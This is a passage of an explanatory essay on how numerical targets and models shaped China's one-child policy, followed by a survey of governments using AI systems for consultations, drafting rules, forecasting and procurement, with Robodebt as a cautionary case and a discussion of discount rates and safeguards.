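people aged a next year = people aged a − 1 this year × share who survive the year

births = sum over all ages of (women of that age × births per woman at that age)

The inputs to a population projection are the number of people at each age, their death rates and the birth rates. Analysts can calculate the population that a given birth rate would lead to, or set a population target for a distant year and look for the birth rate that would reach it.

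Song and a colleague projected that at three births per woman the population would exceed 3 billion by 2050. Taipei Times (2023), in an opinion piece by a campaigner against the policy, reports a projection by Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan of over 4.2 billion by 2080. Song's group also claimed that the ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, although China already had nearly 1 billion people. According to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015), the scientists concluded that reaching this target required a fertility rate closer to one than to two.

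A population projection over a century depends mostly on the assumed fertility rate. If few children die, about 2.1 births per woman keep each generation the same size as the last. Dividing the fertility rate by 2.1 therefore gives the rough size of each generation relative to its parents'. The table applies this ratio over three generations, or about 80 years.

| Births per woman | Size of the great-grandchildren's generation compared with today's |
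|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.9 times |
| 2.7 | 2.1 times |
| 2.1 | Equal |
| 1.5 | 0.36 times |
| 1.0 | 0.11 times |

Chinese women were having about 2.7 children each in 1978, and the rate had halved in eight years. A projection that held it at 3.0 for a century was therefore already unlikely to come true. Using 3.0 instead of 2.7 makes the last generation over a third larger. The model's projections for people already alive were much more reliable, since death rates change slowly.

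The data were also "faulty and inadequate", according to White, and the census that could have checked them was not taken until 1982.

### What the target left out

In 1979 a group of leading scientists announced that the population had to be no more than 1.2 billion in 2000 for China to meet its economic goals. The main goal was a national output of $1,000 per person, which the government later cut to $800. With total output fixed, a population of 1.2 billion would have 25% more per person than the population of 1.5 billion that leaders feared.

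A deadline in 2000 favoured cutting births. A child born in 1980 would be 20 by then and would have spent most of those years consuming food and schooling without earning. Preventing that birth therefore raised output per person before the deadline, while most of the lost work would have come after it.

The choice of goal also hid ageing. Any model that follows people by age can calculate how many old people there will be, but a target for total population gives that number no weight. The equations left out other harms. They treated births per woman as a number the state could set and did not account for how families would respond. Villagers needed children to work the land and a son to support them in old age, because daughters usually joined their husbands' families. A model that left out the preference for sons could not predict what parents would do if their only permitted child was a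 girl.

Liang Zhongtang, who later wrote a history of the policy, warned in 1979 that a one-child limit would leave 150 million lonely old people and place a heavy burden on peasants, according to Salvo's *China Bound*. Marketplace (2010), drawing on the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's research, reports that he argued against the limit at key meetings and lost. Song, whose projections came from a computer, had the prestige of the defence establishment behind him.

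Whyte and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts found that a less drastic policy, a two-child limit with longer gaps between births, could have brought fertility to about the replacement level.

### How much Song's model mattered

Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, calls Song the "scientific architect" of the strict policy and argues that he redefined the population problem, proposed a radical solution and persuaded the leaders that it was the only one. Guo and colleagues largely agree, describing how Song and a colleague presented six computer scenarios at a conference in Chengdu in 1979 and overwhelmed the more cautious arguments of social scientists.

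The order of events suggests that the model played a smaller role. Whyte and colleagues note that leaders were already considering a one-child policy in 1978, and that the scientists' projections supplied a justification after 1979. Guo and colleagues report that since 1978 local governments had been experimenting with rewards for parents who stopped at one child and penalties for those who had three. White adds that by the mid-1970s young couples in the cities felt pressure to have only one child.

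Both accounts could be partly right. Leaders who already wanted tighter limits may have needed the projections to overcome opponents or to justify a strict rule for nearly everyone. An editorial in February 1980 called one child per couple the only and best way to avoid a new peak in births, and an open letter to party members that September launched the policy nationally. But Whyte and colleagues point out that the record of how leaders reached the decision is still unclear. Without better evidence, nobody can say whether they would have chosen a two-child limit if Song had kept working on missiles.

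### Did the policy prevent 400 million births?

Fertility dropped at first after 1980, then rose again and fluctuated for most of the decade, even though China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983 alone. Local officials had targets for the number of operations, so some women who had finished having children and were using contraception had to be sterilised. Such operations met the target without preventing many births, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

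The new rule also weakened the old campaign's successful push for late marriage. Officials concentrated on the number of children, and a new marriage law made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, which explains at least 16% of the rise in fertility in 1981.

The government later claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this number to an official study from the late 1990s, which drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it. Between 1970 and 1998, recorded births fell 338 million short of this projection. Officials then moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the effects of the earlier campaign, and raised the total to 400 million.

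For a more realistic counterfactual, Whyte and colleagues took 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory birth control.

| Births per 1,000 people | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| China without birth control, according to the official study | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| Average of the 16 comparison countries | 26.6 | 22.0 |

China had about 1.25 billion people in 1998, so the choice between these two baselines changes the number of births "prevented" in that year alone by about 8 million. Even the lower baseline may be too high, because China's economy grew faster than most of the 16 countries' economies, and birth rates usually fall as countries get richer. Whyte and colleagues conclude that economic growth caused most of the decline after 1980. Choosing comparison countries also involves judgement, and the 16 include places as different as Jamaica and North Korea.

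Wang et al. (2018) criticise what they call "spreadsheet demography", meaning population arithmetic that ignores social and cultural realities. The campaigner in Taipei Times estimates that China's population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without official limits, far below Song's projection.

### Costs that appeared later

The government relaxed the rule in 1984, after widespread resistance and reports that parents were killing baby girls. Many rural couples whose first child was a girl could then have a second. From the mid-1980s sex-selective abortion became more common. Some research finds that part of the imbalance between boys and girls predates the one-child policy, because the campaign of the 1970s had already led to hundreds of thousands of missing girls.

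The policy's effect on ageing took longer to appear. In 1980 China had 68 children and older people for every 100 people of working age. By 2020 it had 44, according to Scientific American. By this common measure, the economic burden was lighter in 2020 than when the policy began. Having fewer children lowers the ratio at once, but those children later form a smaller workforce just as the larger generation before them retires. The ratio is now set to rise sharply.

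Guo and colleagues report that parents exposed to the 1970s campaign have higher death rates late in life. They also report that the survivors receive fewer visits from their adult children and are more likely to be depressed. A count of deaths ten years after the campaign would not have shown these effects.

Tian, who had worked with Song on the 1980 projection, later argued that the government had promised to change the policy after one generation, and called on it to keep that promise. The government allowed couples nationwide to have two children from 2013 if one partner was an only child, then allowed all couples to have two from 2015 and three from 2021. According to RAND, these changes and later subsidies have not reversed the decline in births. Zhang (2025) calculates in *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* that if birth and death rates stayed at their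 2023 levels, the population would fall to about 400 million some time after 2083. That is well below the 700 million Song's group considered ideal, and the government is now trying to raise the birth rate.

### What two cases can show

The two cases are good evidence that policies can fail in these ways. In the famine, the state used a quota based on old data to take food from the people who had grown it, and political pressure kept the evidence from reaching those who could change the quota. With the birth limit, a precise calculation made the goal seem more authoritative, though it left out much of what mattered to families. Documents, regional comparisons and participants' recollections support these accounts, but how much each cause contributed is still disputed.

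Historians study these two disasters because they went so badly, so they cannot show how often numerical targets lead to disaster. Meng and colleagues note that centrally planned economies accounted for more than 60% of all famine deaths in the twentieth century. That figure reflects where famines were deadliest, but it is little help in estimating how many quotas ended in famine. China kept its procurement system for decades after 1961 without another famine.

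The same state also ran large campaigns that worked. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths before the age of five fell from 206 to 111 per 1,000 births, and Guo and colleagues attribute much of the fall to mass vaccination, basic hygiene and village health workers. To estimate how often central targets fail, a researcher would have to count such campaigns alongside the failures, including the many with middling results that have received little attention.

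## What governments have handed to AI systems and who answers for it

Governments today use AI systems mostly to sort, summarise and draft documents, which is a smaller role than forecasting, searching or deciding. A few are testing or planning systems that would forecast the effects of laws or propose changes to them. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, but the software meant to award contracts is still in development. None of these governments appears to have evaluated the long-run outcome of a policy made with an AI system's help, and the systems are too new for anyone to have ten-year results.

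### Sorting replies and drafting rules

The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult to sort replies to public consultations. The tool finds common themes, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

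According to the government, the tool agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. Suppose a third group of people agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and all three agreed 40% of the time. The third group would match at least one of the others 55 + 55 − 40 = 70% of the time. On a fairer measure of agreement, from 0 to 1, the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

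The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed the themes an AI tool had assigned to responses. Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, whereas two reviewers of the same response chose identical themes only 65% of the time. But every reviewer started from the tool's themes, and two people who separately edit the same draft will usually differ more from each other than from the draft, even if the draft is poor. The evaluation measured only agreement about themes, not whether ministers who read the results made better policy.

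By 2026 the UK government's Consult tool had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. The government announced a waitlist in July because demand exceeded capacity, and it plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing (*Consult*, 2026).

In the United States, the Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini model draft regulations. Undark (2026) reports that a presenter told staff Gemini could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds. According to ProPublica, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a rule needed only to be "good enough", not perfect or even very good. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model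 Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), published in April, still describes the Department of Transportation's use of Gemini as a reported plan.

Irish departments are more cautious. The Irish Times collected their rules from ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. The finance department forbids staff to generate government memos or ministerial speeches with AI, though they may use it as an aid. The transport department allows AI to write first drafts of some official documents if staff review, edit and approve the final version. The enterprise department holds its staff "100 per cent responsible" for whatever they produce with AI. These rules may loosen. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) reports on a paper prepared for a cabinet committee in November.

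### Forecasting effects and proposing changes

Ukraine has begun testing a system that forecasts who will gain and who will lose from a government decision. 24 Kanal's *Як штучний інтелект допомагає владі та які наслідки це матиме для держави?* summarises an interview about it with Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister for digital transformation. The system rates the effect on citizens and businesses as positive, neutral or negative, and names any company or industrial group that would benefit. The ministry eventually wants such a brief for every bill and cabinet decision, so that the prime minister and the speaker of parliament can read it before final approval. The ministry says that people will always make the final decision and that the results are not yet fully reliable.

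These are causal forecasts, but they would be hard to score because the three ratings give no size or date. The article adds that developers could train a model to propose a whole state budget that delivers 2% growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay. That system would search for a budget that meets these goals, and it could meet them by cutting anything the goals don't cover.

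The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, a summary by the law firm Akin, describes a database that would combine laws with court judgments and data on public services, track how laws affect society and suggest amendments. Officials expect the system to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, a government white paper puts coherent law ahead of faster lawmaking and requires human oversight, but treats the system as not yet built. In January 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said that responsibility and authority must remain with humans (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)).

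The Emirati plan is unusual in including a check on the effects of laws, but noise in the data could make that check unreliable. Even if a policy prevented 1% of deaths every year in the hypothetical country, deaths would rise in about half of all years. A system that suggested an amendment after every rise would keep suggesting changes to a good law.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that it would manage and award all public tenders, a change Rama said would make them completely free of corruption. A year later the head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026).

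The plan has also become more modest. DESIblitz reports that Diella is meant to help officials draft terms, set eligibility rules and price ceilings, and check documents, with an expert signing off each stage. According to an undated Media and Information Agency notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year. Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, and now says that anyone with concerns will be able to check a tender by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

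The government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court to settle who is. Prosecutors accuse officials at the state agency that developed and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director. Investigators have found no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this, but the people who write its specifications could still be bribed.

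### Robodebt

Australia handed real decisions to a much simpler system that used no machine learning. The country's welfare agency pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. Under a scheme later known as Robodebt, the agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. If this was more than they had declared while on benefits, and they could not explain the difference, the system claimed back the supposed overpayment.

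Someone might have earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income while on benefits. Averaging their income over the year put it at A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months on benefits, so they appeared to owe money. Officials had previously checked such differences with employers, but now the person had to find payslips that could be several years old.

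Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation, but the scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and the scheme continued. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded a court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. By then the scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

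A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It had heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Holmes criticised several ministers, including Scott Morrison, who had since been prime minister and who rejected her findings. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. It demoted or fined some of those still employed but dismissed nobody. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed its decision in 2025. Taxpayers paid for the refunds and for the compensation the government agreed to in 2020 and 2025.

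Robodebt harmed people within weeks, and each of them could disprove the debt with payslips, yet it ran for more than four years. The agency had little reason to look for errors, since false debts counted towards the promised savings just as real ones did. A health policy that slowly shortened lives would be harder to stop, because people could not show how long they would otherwise have lived.

### Choosing what to aim for

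Even a perfect forecast does not tell a government which policy to adopt. Suppose policy A saves 1,000 lives this year and policy B saves 1,300 lives ten years later. Governments often discount later benefits, which means that they count them for less. At a yearly discount rate r, lives saved t years from now count as

present value = lives ÷ (1 + r)^t

| Yearly discount rate | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
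|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,300 | B |
| 1.5% | 1,000 | 1,120 | B |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1,066 | B |
| 3% | 1,000 | 967 | A |
| 3.5% | 1,000 | 922 | A |

The two policies tie at a discount rate of about 2.7%. The UK Treasury's 2022 guidance on appraising policies recommended 3.5% for most costs and benefits and 1.5% for effects on health and life, so an analyst could favor either policy by choosing between those rates.

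Part of a discount rate can be a forecast, such as the chance that a later government will cancel a policy. If that chance is 1% each year for policy B, its expected benefit falls to about 1,180 lives, and researchers could study how often governments cancel such programmes. The rest is a value judgement that mortality data cannot settle. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that counting later wellbeing for less merely because it comes later is ethically indefensible. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that giving every future generation equal weight could require the present one to make enormous sacrifices.

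Like the discount rate, the decision to count lives or years of life is a choice that affects which policy looks better. If policy A mainly helps people with ten years left to live and policy B helps people with forty, a government that counts years of life will prefer B at any discount rate in the table. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that defining success in foreign policy is partly a political act. They want evaluators to reward systems that show the trade-offs and the uncertainty instead of forcing a single answer. The same applies to health or pensions. An AI system that reports only "adopt A" has used some discount rate, and if ministers did not choose it, it came from a programmer or a supplier's default setting.

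### Arguments for delegating more

Zerzan and the Emirati government want to write laws faster. If a law normally takes two years to write, cutting that time by 70% would save about 17 months. It would not shorten the ten years needed to find out whether the law worked, so the government would pass more laws before learning anything from the earlier ones. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, accepts that governments can use AI but warns against putting so much emphasis on speed. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, that errors in AI drafts are not always obvious and can be very damaging.

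The UK government expects Consult to make the handling of public feedback more consistent across departments. Consistency protects people from the whims of individual officials, and a single rule is easier to audit than thousands of separate judgements. But a consistent system can also repeat the same mistake, as Robodebt did for hundreds of thousands of people.

The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 1997 that some decisions should be moved further away from elections. He said the reasons for an independent central bank, such as technical complexity and effects that take a long time to appear, also apply to areas like tax. Blinder had human experts in mind, but AI systems don't stand for election either. The comparison fails on oversight, because lawmakers can question central bankers in public and see inflation figures every month. An AI system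 would be independent of voters but would still depend on whoever writes its instructions, and there would be no monthly figure for judging a ten-year policy.

In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Laura Gilbert, who used to run data science in Downing Street, compares AI with how governments work now. She recalls watching a few men invent a policy overnight over pizza and beer. She adds that officials sometimes choose such a long time horizon that everyone responsible has moved on before anyone can tell whether the policy worked.

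Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales that began in 2014. The Ministry of Justice paid private companies according to whether offenders committed new crimes, but the data took two years to arrive and could not show which company deserved the credit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, while the number of new offences by each reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Gilbert argues that such failures happen because nobody asks the right questions, and that an AI adviser could ask them cheaply. But probation staff had objected to this reform, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. The ministry ignored them and could have ignored an AI adviser too.

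### Arguments against

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that governments need systems they can audit and own, with someone who can be held accountable for who did what and when. *Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, meets part of this demand by listing the director of the Incubator for AI as the senior responsible owner. The director answers for the tool, while ministers answer for the policies. Responsibility is harder to assign when a minister adopts a policy because of a system's forecast and the forecast proves wrong ten years later, since the minister can blame the forecast and the developers can point out that they did not adopt the policy.

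People also need a way to challenge a decision. Wallach notes that American judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if an agency did not follow the required procedures, so hasty AI drafting may take more time than it saves. Courts are better at checking whether an agency gave reasons and considered objections than at judging whether a ten-year forecast of deaths was sound, and people harmed by an unsound forecast may never find out.

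People can also target AI tools that read public comments. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, points out that people can already use AI to object to planning applications in the UK, and that large numbers of generated replies could discredit a consultation. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, says officials are aware of the risk of relying on AI outputs. She wants people to check the themes the tool identifies and departments to disclose when they have used one.

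Bryson also worries that an outage, a sudden change to a model or a supplier's bargaining power could alter public decisions. Pozniak and Sania add that ministries and allied countries that share a supplier may all make the same mistake at once, and that a department may struggle to leave a supplier whose software its other systems depend on. The Incubator for AI publishes Consult's code, which helps, but open code gives a government little independence if a company owns the language model behind it. Long horizons make this dependence worse, because a supplier may replace its model many times in ten years, and each new model would lack its predecessors' record of forecasts.

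Some critics reject delegation even to a system that works well. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* argues that the state is not a machine and that only living beings can do politics. On this view, a law has authority because people who answer to voters debated and chose it. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* describes a case that partly meets this objection. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written for a councillor. The post approves of this kind of help because elected people still voted, but says the councillor should have told his colleagues before the vote.

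### Which safeguards would help

Staged adoption means starting a policy in a few places before extending it. Suppose a health policy in the hypothetical country raises deaths by 1% without anyone knowing. If the government starts with a tenth of the population for three years, the policy kills about 240 people in that time, instead of the 2,400 it would kill if adopted nationwide at once. But even if the districts are otherwise alike, analysts would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the harm, though they would almost certainly detect a 5% increase in deaths. Staging therefore protects well against large, fast harms but poorly against small or slow ones. It also delays the benefits of good policies. If the policy instead prevented 1% of deaths, about 2,160 people would die who would have been saved by immediate nationwide adoption.

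An expiry date on a policy forces a later government to decide whether to renew it, which is useful for policies that persist mainly because nobody reviews them. It helps little if the policy expires before its results appear, or if the people who benefit from it are well organised. The US Congress wrote an expiry date into its 2001 tax cuts, then extended them and made most of them permanent.

Monitoring should cover more than the outcome a policy targets. The Australian agency could have tracked how many people got their debts cancelled on appeal, as well as the money it recovered. But tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If officials track 100 unrelated measures and apply the customary one-in-twenty standard, about five will appear to change each year by chance. To reduce the chance of any false alarm to one in twenty, officials would have to ignore changes smaller than about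 3.5 times the typical random variation, instead of twice, and would miss more real harms.

Hager and colleagues describe adaptive management, which builds monitoring into a plan from the start. Planners decide now and expect to revise their models as data arrive. The paper's example is protecting coastal land for migrating birds when nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The method works where officials can act a little at a time, as when buying land, but it suits a currency union or a dam much less.

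Governments could also publish a forecast with every major policy and have an independent body score it later. Ukraine's briefs would be a natural place to start if each included a number, a date and a probability. Adopting policies in stages could provide the comparison group that scoring needs. The record would build slowly, but within two or three years it would show which forecasters were badly overconfident about early results.

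Almost every government described here relies on a person to approve the AI system's output. In the disability benefits consultation, reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. That may be enough for a few sentences, and the responses they checked in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words. In the water review, if the 22 hours were the total time spent, the experts averaged 1.6 seconds per response, so they could have read only a sample. An official who gets a forecast of deaths in 2036 could study it for a week and still be unable to confirm it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". Ireland's rule that staff are fully responsible could put them in that position if AI begins to do more of the work.

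Pozniak and Sania suggest breaking foreign-policy work into smaller tasks that people can evaluate, and checking the steps of the reasoning instead of waiting for the outcome, as in process-based supervision. For a food subsidy, one official could check the prices, another the number of poor households, and a third the evidence that better-fed children survive more often. Each could honestly sign for their own part, but somebody would still have to sign for the assumption that farmers, families and later governments will behave as forecast.
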